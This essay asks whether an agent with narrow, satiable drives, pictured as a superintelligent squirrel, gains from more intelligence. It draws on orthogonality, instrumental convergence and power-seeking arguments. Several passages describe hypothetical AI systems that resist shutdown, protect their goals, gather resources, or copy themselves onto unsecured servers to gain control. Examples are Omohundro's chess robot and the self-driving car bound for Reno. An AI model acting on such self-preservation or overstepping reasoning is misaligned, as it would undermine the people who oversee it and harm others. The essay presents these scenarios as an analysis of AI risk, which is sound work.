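# Would a highly intelligent agent with narrow instinctual drives gain much from more intelligence?

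## The question and the ideas behind it

Squirrels spend much of the autumn burying nuts by instinct, without working out that winter is coming and that a store of food would help. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that squirrels hoard nuts "because they want to hoard nuts" in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ancestral squirrels with a slight urge to hide food survived more winters than those without it, so the urge spread without any squirrel having to understand what it was for.

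Suppose a squirrel became ten times as intelligent but kept the same body and the same desires for food, warmth, safety and burying nuts. Intelligence here means the ability to understand the world and find plans that work, whatever the goal. Some gains would be immediate. The few studies on the subject suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide, mostly, it seems, because they forget where they put them. A squirrel that forgot nothing could eat more than three times as many nuts for the same amount of digging. It could also dig far less, though it might not want to, since it likes burying nuts. It could choose a drier nest and learn when the neighbour's cat is outside. Further gains are hard to name, because the squirrel would already be fed, warm and safe, and nothing it wants requires more advanced skills such as metalworking.

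How much such an animal would gain from still more intelligence, and whether anyone would have reason to fear it, depends on how intelligence relates to motive. Philosophers and AI researchers have taken up the question because people often treat rising capability as the source of danger in AI. An early doubt about this view appeared in *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), in which a brain engineer wrote that intelligence "isn't enough to impact the world all by itself". The essay's example was Marvin, the superintelligent robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has no big goal and mostly uses his mind to sit around and complain.

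### The argument in steps

A drive is a built-in motive, one the agent did not reason its way to. Drives can be very literal. In studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, beavers plugged holes at the sound of running water but ignored visible leaks that the experimenters had silenced. A drive is narrow if it concerns few things, usually near the agent in space and time. It is satiable if the agent can get enough of its object that more adds nothing, and open-ended if more is always better. Thirst is narrow and satiable, while a collector's passion for one country's stamps is narrow but may well be open-ended.

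With those terms, the argument about the clever squirrel runs as follows.

1. Intelligence supplies plans. It does not supply the wants that the plans serve.
2. An agent draws on its intelligence only where a better plan would get it more of something it wants.
3. Some agents have only narrow, satiable drives.
4. A modest level of intelligence is enough to meet those drives about as fully as the agent's body and surroundings allow.
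5. Above that level, the marginal return to intelligence (how much one further step in intelligence adds to what the agent achieves) is therefore close to zero.
6. An agent that would gain nothing from a large plan, such as taking control of the whole forest, does not carry it out.
7. So capability alone does not produce dangerous behaviour. Danger also requires motives that make large plans worth carrying out.

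This conclusion leaves open how many agents, animal or artificial, have drives narrow enough for it to apply. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still think advanced AI very dangerous, because they expect companies to build systems with much larger goals than a squirrel's.

The argument works only if the agent's drives are satiable as well as narrow, and even a squirrel's may not all be. Its hunger stops after a meal, but its urge to bury nuts may either fade once enough are buried or last as long as there is a nut within reach. If the urge never fades, a highly intelligent squirrel could use more intelligence to get more nuts, for example by growing orchards or getting into a warehouse. It can take some work to find out which of a real animal's drives are satiable.

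### Getting more, changing more, doing harm

People tend to confuse three questions here. The first is whether more intelligence gets the agent more of what it wants. The second is whether it increases the agent's impact, meaning how much the agent changes the world, whether or not it wants or notices the change. The third is whether it increases the danger, meaning the chance and size of harm to others.

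The answers can differ for the same animal. Forgotten acorns sometimes grow into oaks, so a forgetful squirrel plants trees without intending to or noticing. With a perfect memory, it would get more of what it wants, but one of its largest effects on the forest would shrink. Impact can also grow without much danger, as when a squirrel buries more acorns than it could eat and some of them grow into a wood. Danger also depends on things outside the agent, such as who else needs the nuts and whether they can defend them.

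The argument in steps is mostly about whether the squirrel gains from more intelligence, and it concludes that past a certain point the squirrel doesn't. The sixth step extends the argument to danger by assuming that large effects come from large plans. A critic can accept that the squirrel gains nothing and still deny that its effects stay small.

### Goals and two theses about them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. The same behaviour can be either. For an ordinary squirrel, burying nuts is a final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a squirrel that wants only to pass on its genes and stores nuts to survive until spring. For that squirrel, burying nuts is instrumental, and it might bury them better, choosing hiding places that are easier to remember and safer from other foragers.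 The two squirrels would usually look alike in autumn. But if there were a full feeder outside the nest all winter, the second squirrel would have a reason to stop burying nuts, while the ordinary squirrel would continue.

The first step of the argument rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is an artificial mind whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such a mind could be brilliant at counting sand and never come to care about anything else.

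The thesis has limits, since a very dim system may lack the memory to hold very complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out wisdom and moral insight. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and motives are possible, not which ones evolution or engineers are likely to produce. People on both sides of the dispute can therefore accept it, even though it allows for a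 superhuman squirrel that wants only nuts and a warm nest.

They disagree about instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful. Bostrom lists five such instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent with a goal that extends some way into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. How much this matters depends on the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future its goals reach. A squirrel whose wants extend only to this evening has less reason to plan for next year. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics whose work on neural networks underlies much of current AI, put the argument bluntly at a conference in August 2025. According to *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models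 with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025), he expects any smart AI to develop two subgoals very quickly, to stay alive and to get more control.

Stephen Omohundro, who argued for convergence before Bostrom did, called these tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom objects that the word suggests a felt urge. He remarks that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although most people with an income have good instrumental reasons to do it. Here "drive" means only a built-in motive, and a goal that an agent reaches by reasoning is called instrumental.

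In the statement of convergence, Bostrom reasons that because certain things would help with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines this inference by separating the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the further claim that the agent will seek power, meaning act to gain resources or control. A much stronger claim is that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if sure of getting away with it, out of regard for other people, fairness and the rule of law.

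Something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, whatever one thinks of the prospects for AI systems with scruples. But the squirrel and the philosopher leave the bank alone for different reasons. Thorstad has a use for the money, but his other values outweigh it. The squirrel has no significant competing values, and would hold back because power beyond some small amount is no use to it. If that turned out to be false, nothing else in its character would stop it.

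"Ten times as intelligent" is loose shorthand here for being far better at understanding and planning in most of the situations the agent meets. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that general intelligence is the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and that no single number captures it without arbitrary choices.

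### Why it matters for AI risk

People often explain the risk from AI by comparing humans with other apes. Campanella (2024) gives the usual form of this comparison, known as the gorilla problem: humans and gorillas share an ancestor, humans developed much bigger brains, and humans came to dominate the world. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls the AI version the "second species" argument. Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which give them more control over the world than any other species has. If AI systems become better than people at the same tasks and do not want to obey, humanity drops to second place. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2024 passage reproduced on the AI Impacts wiki, summarizes this as advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, and adds that the logic is "very far from airtight".

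One weakness of the comparison between humans and gorillas is that they differ in what they want as well as in intelligence. Bostrom observes that people usually seek far more than they need to live, and that much of this accumulation has social motives such as status and influence. We therefore cannot tell from human history alone how much of our dominance comes from intelligence and how much from wanting more. A gorilla with a human's intelligence and a gorilla's wants would help separate the two, but no such animal is known. Ngo avoids the confusion by treating greater intelligence and long-term, large-scale goals as separate premises, each in need of its own defence.

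Other writers on AI risk differ in how much weight they give to capability and to goals. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026), reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that AI has crossed a threshold of capability at which, "whatever its objectives are, it's going to achieve them". How alarming this is depends on the objectives. A superhuman squirrel would achieve its objectives too, and then presumably stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, explicitly includes goals as a factor. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes its statement that loss of control becomes more likely when AI systems have goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Hinton talks about subgoals, but he also puts some hope in motive. According to Rogelberg, Hinton's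 only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, and the baby's control depends on the mother's drive.

Some of this disagreement is open to evidence, because what motives a capable system will have and what it will do with them are mostly questions of cause and prediction. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, and compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair. On existential risk, 40.1 percent of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the others were settled) were about cause and effect, 25.7 percent were about forecasts, and only 11.1 percent were about values. One optimist argument, similar to the squirrel argument, was that AI lacks the drives that would motivate it to do great harm because people design it and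 evolution did not shape it. A common pessimist argument was that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The study covered guests of a single podcast, so the percentages may not carry over to the wider debate.

There are four main positions on the squirrel. The first is the argument above, that an agent with narrow, satiable drives soon runs out of uses for extra intelligence. The second, based on instrumental convergence, is that more power helps with almost any goal, even a modest one, so a clever enough agent always has more to gain. The third is that narrow drives broaden as the agent understands more and finds more things to which they apply. Finally, some accept that the squirrel would never become ambitious but expect it to have large effects anyway, since a very capable agent can change a great deal while pursuing something small.

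## The case that narrow drives leave extra intelligence little to do

Power is useful for many different goals, which is known as instrumental convergence, but some goals are too small to benefit from it. Ngo argued in a 2020 essay that convergence leads to dangerous power-seeking only in agents that meet two conditions: their final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from things like extra resources and better technology, and they pursue those things even when the results are extreme. A squirrel that wants dinner and a dry nest doesn't meet the first condition, because controlling the whole county wouldn't make its dinner any better.

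Ngo suggests that many people find this hard to believe because we all earn and save money, and can easily imagine doing it better if we were cleverer. But people also evolved short-term drives that happen to bring them power, including a liking for power itself, so it is hard to know how much human power-seeking comes from reasoning about what power is good for. Humans conquered the world over centuries without anyone having to plan it, because many individuals each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further. This also gives some support to the other side, since it means a species can take over a planet without any of its members aiming to.

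### Six parts of agency

Ngo's essay lists six traits that an agent needs, besides intelligence, to seek power as a means to an end. An agent can have each trait to a greater or lesser degree.

| Trait | What the agent does | A very clever squirrel without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Predicts where every acorn will fall but leaves its own digging out of the forecast |
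| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | Knows how orchards grow but only ever considers the next few minutes |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by how good their outcomes are | Buries nuts in the approved way even when it can see that they will rot |
| Scale | Gives weight to effects that are far away or far in the future | Plans superbly for tonight's dinner |
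| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | Builds up a store in the morning and scatters it in the afternoon |
| Flexibility | Changes the plan when circumstances change | Keeps to its route after the oak at the end of it has fallen |

An agent that does little planning could understand the world extremely well and still do very little with that understanding. Ngo's example is a question-answering system that only considers ways of breaking a question into smaller questions. It could explain how a bank's alarm works, but it would not consider robbing the bank. Drives can also work without any planning, like a squirrel's urge to bury nuts. The online material for If Anyone Builds It compares this urge to the flattery of some chatbots, which looks more like an impulse that training reinforced than a strategy for helping the user. Such an impulse can still harm a user,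 for instance one at risk of psychosis, even though the chatbot isn't carrying out a plan.

An agent without scale can have all the other traits in full. It can plan expertly, never work against itself, and adjust at once when something goes wrong. It will find the better of two routes to tonight's dinner. But a plan to control the forest by next spring wouldn't help it get that dinner, and would probably get in the way.

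Small goals are therefore a firmer safeguard than a lack of planning. An agent that doesn't plan may have plenty of use for power but never look for it, so a modest improvement in planning could change its behaviour completely. An agent with small goals can understand a large plan and still have no use for it, so the argument about the squirrel is strongest when it rests on the size of the agent's goals. It would also be odd to rest it on a lack of planning, because finding plans that work is a large part of what intelligence means here.

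Ngo expects a more intelligent system to acquire the six traits more easily, but he argues that they have to develop during training and won't appear unless something selects for them. In support, he cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills that seem hardest to people are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Engineers might therefore find it easier to build an AI that can do scientific research than one with desires like ours. This is fairly weak support, since people may still build something difficult if enough of them want it. Ngo himself expects economic pressure towards more agentic systems, because they will be more useful.

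### Cleverness without ambition

Neuroscientist Anthony Zador and deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun reach a similar view from biology in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence, like horns or claws, helps an animal survive but does not create a wish to dominate. People confuse intelligence with that wish, they say, because our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom intelligence was a route to high rank. AI systems have not been through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct, or the urge to dominate that goes with it in humans.

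Their best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Since males and females of the same species are presumably about equally intelligent, the comparison holds intelligence roughly constant while the motive varies. This supports the claim that wanting to dominate isn't part of being intelligent.

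Zador and LeCun's argument removes one source of power-seeking, a built-in drive for dominance, but leaves open whether an agent could reason its way to seeking power as a means to another goal. Suppose a female elephant had no taste for rank but wanted, above all else, to keep one waterhole full for ever. She might find that she needed a good deal of control over who drank there and over the river that fed it. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, which is true of this elephant too.

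In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk posted on his site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski describes a former roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met, and who did nothing but lie around, smoke cannabis and play the online game World of Warcraft. He suggests that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion might use them only to get people to bring it brownies. He argues that anyone who expects an intelligent agent to improve itself without end, or to conquer the galaxy, is assuming something about its motives.

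The roommate example shows that great ability (by human standards) can go with small wants, but one case can't show how often it does. Elsewhere in the same talk, Cegłowski argues against this combination. He rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motives. In his view, an AI built to fill the universe with paperclips, a stock example in the debate, would more likely spend its time writing poems about them. If he is right, a superhuman squirrel that wants only food, warmth, safety and nuts is about as unlikely as the paperclip-maker. His stories about cats that won't get into carriers and emus that defeated the Australian army illustrate a separate point, that intelligence often fails against practical obstacles.

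In notes from September 2021, Ngo sharpens the argument by comparing two real animals, humans and chimpanzees. He lists three main differences: humans have bigger brains, grow up in a rich culture, and have a range of small adaptations in motivation and attention, such as an infant's fascination with language and mimicry. He thinks these small adaptations explain much of the gap in what the two species can do. Chimpanzees have a fairly general intelligence, but without the urges that make human children such good cultural learners, they put little of it into skills that an economy would pay for.

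Ngo therefore predicts that chimpanzees with human urges to learn and cooperate could do manual jobs, and plausibly operate machinery, if they grew up in a culture as rich as ours. He also claims that a species no more intelligent than chimpanzees would be better at science than we are if it were as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival.

Nobody can run either experiment. The nearest real cases are chimpanzees raised by human families, such as Washoe, and Ngo calls those results moderately impressive but very uncertain, with a probable bias towards positive findings. He also admits that the species of chimpanzee-level scientists is a pretty weird thought experiment. If he is right, though, narrow drives leave an animal's abilities unused and also affect which abilities it develops. A real squirrel with a much better brain might never learn enough about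 metal to know that metal was useless to it. This strengthens the argument for animals that have to learn what they know, but not for the hypothetical squirrel, which already understands the world better than we do.

### A model with numbers

A small model shows more exactly what the argument needs. Let *i* be the squirrel's level of intelligence, and suppose that its chance of getting dinner on any given day is

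1 − e^(−i)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. The chance of going hungry is then e^(−i), so each further step of intelligence removes about 63 percent of the hungry days that remain. For comparison, imagine a second agent with an open-ended goal, whose results grow as e^i. Each step multiplies what it achieves by about 2.7.

| Intelligence (i) | Chance of dinner | Gain from the last step | Hungry days a year | Results of the open-ended goal |
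|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | – | 134 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 86% | 23 points | 49 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 9 points | 18 | 20 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points | 7 | 55 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 point | 2 | 148 |

Going from level 4 to level 5 gets the squirrel about four more dinners a year. The same step adds more to the second agent's results than all of its earlier intelligence did. By level 10 the squirrel misses one dinner in about sixty years, which is far longer than a squirrel lives. The marginal return to intelligence is the slope of each curve, which is e^(−i) for dinner and shrinks towards zero, but is e^i for the open-ended goal and keeps growing.

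Nobody has measured curves like these, and their shapes depend partly on how we choose to measure intelligence, which has no natural unit. If we measured it by *j* = e^i instead, progress on the open-ended goal would grow in a straight line, and the chance of dinner would be 1 − 1/j. But the chance of dinner can't exceed 1 on any scale. A squirrel that eats on 95 days out of 100 can gain at most five more days, however much its intelligence improves.

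A goal with no upper limit always leaves something to gain, but more intelligence may still add very little. World of Warcraft has no natural end, so the roommate's drive to play it may well have been open-ended. But the number of hours in a day presumably limited his playing, and being smarter would not have given him many more hours to play.

### Four properties of a drive

When people call a drive narrow or modest, they tend to confuse four properties that the model helps to separate: breadth, ceiling, difficulty and horizon. A narrow drive has little breadth. A satiable drive has a ceiling, the point at which the agent has enough, and the drive's difficulty is how much intelligence the agent needs to get near that point.

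The breadth of an agent's drives matters least. An agent that only wants more and more paperclips has a narrow interest, but because that interest is open-ended, the agent may always have a use for a better plan. A retired couple who enjoy gardening, music, old friends, crosswords and trips to the sea have broad interests, but they can satisfy all of them on a small pension, so a sudden leap in intelligence might do little for them. Breadth does have an indirect effect, because an agent with more drives is more likely to have at least one that is open-ended or very hard to satisfy.

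The harder a goal is, the longer the returns to intelligence last before they flatten. An agent that wants only to prove one particular theorem has a narrow goal with a clear ceiling, since a second proof adds nothing. The model can account for this by dividing *i* by a difficulty *d*, so that the chance of success is 1 − e^(−i/d). If dinner has a difficulty of 1 and the theorem has a difficulty of 10, then at level 5 the squirrel is 99 percent sure of its dinner, while the mathematician has only a 39 percent chance of a proof. Moving to level 6 adds less than half a percentage point for the squirrel and about six points for the mathematician. The mathematician doesn't reach 95 percent until level 30, so it can use more intelligence long after the squirrel has almost nothing left to gain, but only until it has the proof.

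The effect of time horizon is more complicated. Suppose the squirrel wants to eat every night for a year. If each day's luck is independent of the last, its chance of doing so at level i is (1 − e^(−i))^365, which is 8 percent at level 5, 40 percent at level 6, 72 percent at level 7, 88 percent at level 8 and 96 percent at level 9. Moving from level 5 to level 6 adds almost nothing to the chance of eating tonight, but it adds 32 percentage points to the chance of eating every night for a year.

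So an animal whose wants are easy to meet on any one day can still benefit from much more intelligence if it cares about meeting them every day for a long time. The returns eventually flatten, and making the horizon ten times longer delays this by only about 2.3 steps, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the horizon. This also depends on the squirrel caring about an unbroken run. If it just prefers eating on more days to eating on fewer, its returns over a year level off at the same point as its returns for a single day.

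The imaginary memoirs in Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026) show how much can depend on these properties. They describe humans whose motives all centre on serving ants. Conitzer's subject is whether people could give sensible instructions to an AI as far above them as they are above ants, but several of the memoirs also work as tests of the squirrel argument.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their ant colonies and spear anteaters, which gives them deep satisfaction. Then the ants start dying in large numbers from a disease. The humans have no theory of infection and don't try to develop one, and they aren't especially troubled because they are still doing their tasks well. More science would have helped the ants a great deal, but the humans would have gained nothing from it, because their drives concern the tasks and not the ants' survival.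 In a later memoir, the humans study the world in their spare time and quickly identify the fungus that is killing the colonies. With fewer bridges to build and fewer anteaters to kill, they have more time to study. This is a very pure form of the squirrel argument, because the humans' understanding grows while what they do for the ants hardly changes.

Two other memoirs start from motives that sound just as modest. In one, the humans enjoy killing anteaters beside an ant colony and can never get enough of it. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals right next to the ants to spear them at once. Sometimes they are too slow, and an anteater eats many ants first. In the other, the humans want the ants to be safe, with no limit on how safe or for how long. They fill Mars with laboratories, take over other planets and work on moving the Earth out of harm's way as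 the sun changes, while the ants stay in their hills and never learn that planets exist.

These stories prove nothing about what real agents would do, but they do show how little a phrase like "it only wants to look after the ants" tells us. That would be a fair first description of the humans in all four memoirs, two of which end with the humans reorganising a landscape or a galaxy. Whether a drive is modest in the way the argument needs depends on whether some amount of its object is enough, and whether the agent stops caring after a certain time.

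### How intelligent such an agent could be

Whether a mind far above the human level would keep small goals is closely related to a question that Ngo and Yudkowsky debated over chat in September 2021. Ngo thought it plausible that people could build AI systems much better than humans at understanding the world and much less inclined to act on it. In his view, emotions and reward signals left over from evolution drive people to pursue goals, and without them we would be "much safer but not that much worse at pattern recognition". He gave the example of an AI that proves theorems far beyond human ability but has no goals about the outside world. He also suggested that humans want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe, though he soon agreed that this was not the only reason.

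Yudkowsky replied that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones, because the two skills have almost everything in common. He thinks the reasoning behind hard intellectual work overlaps in the same way with the reasoning that would let a system take power. He made a partial exception for formal mathematics, saying that it would plausibly be much easier to make a superhuman theorem-prover that had no agency, and that nearly every other profitable use of AI looked more dangerous. Because he made this exception in advance, an AI's success at proving theorems is not by itself evidence against his view.

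A defender of the squirrel argument can accept the comparison with cars. A squirrel that can plan the perfect dinner can also plan the capture of a forest, but the defender claims only that it has no reason to. The comparison does show how much depends on the drives staying as they are. If an ordinary squirrel's urge to bury nuts no longer had a limit, it would dig some extra holes in the lawn. After the same change, the superhuman squirrel would already have everything it needed to act on its new urge. Extra intelligence may be of no use to such an animal and still make any mistake about its motives far more dangerous.

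Ngo himself has doubts about extremely intelligent systems. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview, he told Filan that he and Yudkowsky agreed more than their debate suggested. He sees intelligence as closely linked to abstraction, the ability to zoom out and see a larger pattern. People want an AI system to do this with nearly everything, but they don't want it to work its way up from a small goal to a large one. Ngo accepts that this exception gets incredibly hard to maintain as general intelligence approaches its limits, but he hopes it can be maintained in systems around the human level or noticeably above it.

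Another reason for Ngo's hope was that AI systems might overtake people at useful intellectual work well before they overtake them at gaining power. The environment in which humans evolved made them specialists in expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, but they are not very specialised in mathematical research or economics. Ngo still expects AI systems to overtake people at all of these eventually.

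This claim is more limited than the one about the squirrel, which is supposed to hold at any level of intelligence. Ngo doubts that a very intelligent agent's goals would stay small.

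## The reply that almost any goal rewards more power

People who think almost any goal rewards power can accept that the squirrel's goals stay small. They reply that an agent can still fail to achieve small goals, and that power makes failure less likely. A squirrel that ate tonight may go hungry next week, and a storm could bring down even the driest nest. The classic statement of this reply starts with a machine whose goal also sounds harmless.

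### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) begins his paper on the "basic AI drives" with a robot that plays chess. He argues that, unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and collect resources without regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody programmed it to do these things. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he says the robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

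1. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, including actions away from the board.
2. One such action is to change its own software. A better algorithm would improve every later game, but a slip that altered its goal could spoil them all, so the robot has reason to get clear about what its goal is.
3. It then protects that goal. In an example from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), someone tries to make the robot like checkers as well. It resists, because it would end up playing less chess.
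4. It protects itself, because a robot that is off plays no chess at all.
5. It gathers space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. Nothing in its own goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts on the way.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, puts the argument for self-protection simply: if you want to play good chess, and you can't play once you are turned off, you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, while adults at his lectures have stood up and screamed at him.

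Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why a machine with a jumble of inclinations would behave so single-mindedly. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and other agents can take its money by selling it one trip after another. The only sure way to avoid such losses is to act as if maximising expected utility, which means scoring each outcome by how desirable it is and choosing the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for weaknesses like these circular preferences and remove them.

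The objection in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) fits ordinary chess programs very well, because their goals have meaning only within the set of moves they search. With more computing power, such a program looks at more moves, but it never considers guarding its plug, because that isn't a move. The objection doesn't apply to the squirrel, whose wants are about real food and real cats, or to a robot that plans in the real world. People still take the robot case seriously. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that the field's standard textbook has since repeated the example, with a chess machine that blackmails its opponent and hijacks extra computers because winning is its only objective.

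The bigger difficulty is that the robot's goal is narrow but open-ended, since there is always another game to play. If it wanted only to finish its current game, it would have no reason to stay switched on after checkmate. The example therefore shows that a narrow goal can reward power, but it doesn't yet show this for goals that can be fully satisfied.

### Bostrom's five goals and their limits

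Bostrom's list of convergent goals overlaps a good deal with Omohundro's, but he is more careful about exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent that is still around can go on working for its goal | A program with many copies may not mind losing one |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work for something else | A new goal, such as keeping promises, may win the trust of others |
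| Becoming more intelligent | It makes better decisions | Learning takes time and effort, and good advice may do instead |
| Improving technology | It gets more out of the same materials | The invention may cost more than it is worth to this agent |
| Acquiring resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | They may be expensive to get, or rivals may already hold them |

Some philosophers reject the second row altogether. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argued in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. One natural answer is that the agent chooses before its goal changes. While the robot still cares only about chess, it can foresee that liking checkers will mean less chess, and that may be enough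 to make it resist the change.

Bostrom comes closest to addressing the squirrel example when he discusses resources. He asks whether a superintelligence with no rivals might be content with a modest amount, say enough computers to run its own mind. He calls this supposition "entirely unwarranted", because spare resources can go into backups and defences. And once a civilisation can build a probe that copies itself, a single launch gets it a large part of the universe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were nearly useless.

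Bostrom applies this even to an agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet. That agent could use the rest of the cosmos to compute better ways of arranging the planet and to build stronger defenses around it. Each further addition would help less, but it would also take less effort. The argument therefore depends heavily on how easy expansion is, and Bostrom accepts that agents without the technology to make it easy may gain too little from expanding to justify the effort. That seems to include most agents that have ever lived.

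### From 99 percent towards certainty

An agent with a satiable drive can have enough food and still be unsure of keeping it. Suppose a squirrel is 99 percent sure of its next meal, as it was at level 5 of the earlier model. It has no use for a second dinner, but it could still reduce the one percent risk of going without. It could block the gap in the fence that the cat comes through, hide a reserve in a second tree, or find out which neighbour owns a shotgun.

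Bostrom makes the same point about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be quite certain that it has made 32, or that all of them meet the specification. So it counts again, runs more tests, and gathers resources for still more. Raising its confidence from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 0.9 of a percentage point, and going from 99.9 to 99.99 adds only 0.09. All the tests after 99 percent add less than one point in total. But if the agent maximises expected utility and loses nothing by testing, it has no reason to stop.

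We can write the condition as an inequality. The agent acts when

Δp × V > C

where Δp is the increase in the chance that its drive is met, V is how much meeting the drive is worth to the agent, and C is everything it gives up by acting, in the same units.

Suppose one dinner is worth 100 units to the squirrel. Blocking the gap in the fence raises tonight's chance of dinner from 99 to 99.5 percent, which is worth 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 units. The squirrel loses only 0.1 units by spending a few minutes in the cold, so it blocks the gap.

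Taking over the forest would raise the chance further, to 99.9 percent a night. For a squirrel that cares about a single dinner, this is worth 0.004 × 100 = 0.4 units. The squirrel would lose 50 units to months of planning, fighting and bad weather, so it stays at home.

The result changes if the squirrel cares about more dinners. It gives up the 50 units once but gains 0.4 every night that it holds the forest, so it breaks even after 125 nights. A squirrel that cares about every dinner in the coming year gains 146 units in return for the 50, and has good reason to take the forest. Its drive is as narrow as before, and a single dinner still satisfies it each night. So a satiable drive doesn't stop an agent from seeking power if the agent looks far ahead and large plans require little sacrifice.

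Greater intelligence may itself reduce the drawbacks of large plans. The philosopher Gallow warns in *Instrumental Divergence* against assuming this about a superintelligence, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and we may not know what it wants. But we do know that the squirrel dislikes cold, danger and missed meals, and a better plan could involve less of all three.

Risk gives contented agents a reason not to seek power, because they have more to lose. Suppose a successful conquest would make dinner certain and a failed one would mean starvation. A squirrel that is already 99 percent sure of dinner should try only if the plan is more than 99 percent reliable. By contrast, an agent that could win a million paperclips by risking its only one should accept any odds better than one in a million. A superhuman planner might well find plans that are reliable enough for the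 squirrel, however.

Safety is probably the squirrel's hardest drive to satisfy. The squirrel can eat until it is full, but safety concerns what might happen, so there is more to do as long as any danger remains. A snug nest with no cat in sight may be enough if the squirrel only wants to feel safe, but no nest can guarantee that it is safe, if that is what it wants.

An agent's other values also count against seeking power, as Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing a bank. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

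### The car bound for Reno

In Ngo's *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of comments on his report, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tells a story about how little it might take to reverse the inequality. A self-driving car wants only to reach Reno as fast as possible while obeying the law and keeping its passengers safe. At a traffic light, it wonders whether it is in a computer simulation. If so, whoever runs the simulation could shrink the distance to Reno to one metre.

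The car notices an unsecured server within range and puts a copy of itself there. The copy will take over a lot of computing power and try to make a deal with the simulator, probably by building an AI that shares the simulator's values. If there is no simulator, this will be a disaster for humanity, but it will happen too slowly to delay the trip.

If the drive takes three hours and the scheme has a one-in-a-billion chance of working, the expected saving is about 11 millionths of a second. The car is waiting at a red light anyway, so a strict maximiser loses nothing by trying the scheme and goes ahead.

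Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, answered that the car still seemed unbounded in an important sense. He said a bounded agent would notice the possible deal but not pursue it, because its chance of success fell below some threshold. Kokotajlo replied that engineers already want cars to take precautions that cut the chance of an accident by tiny fractions of a percent, and a threshold high enough to exclude the deal might exclude some of those precautions too. He added that the deal would have a large benefit, since it would cut a journey of hours to one second.

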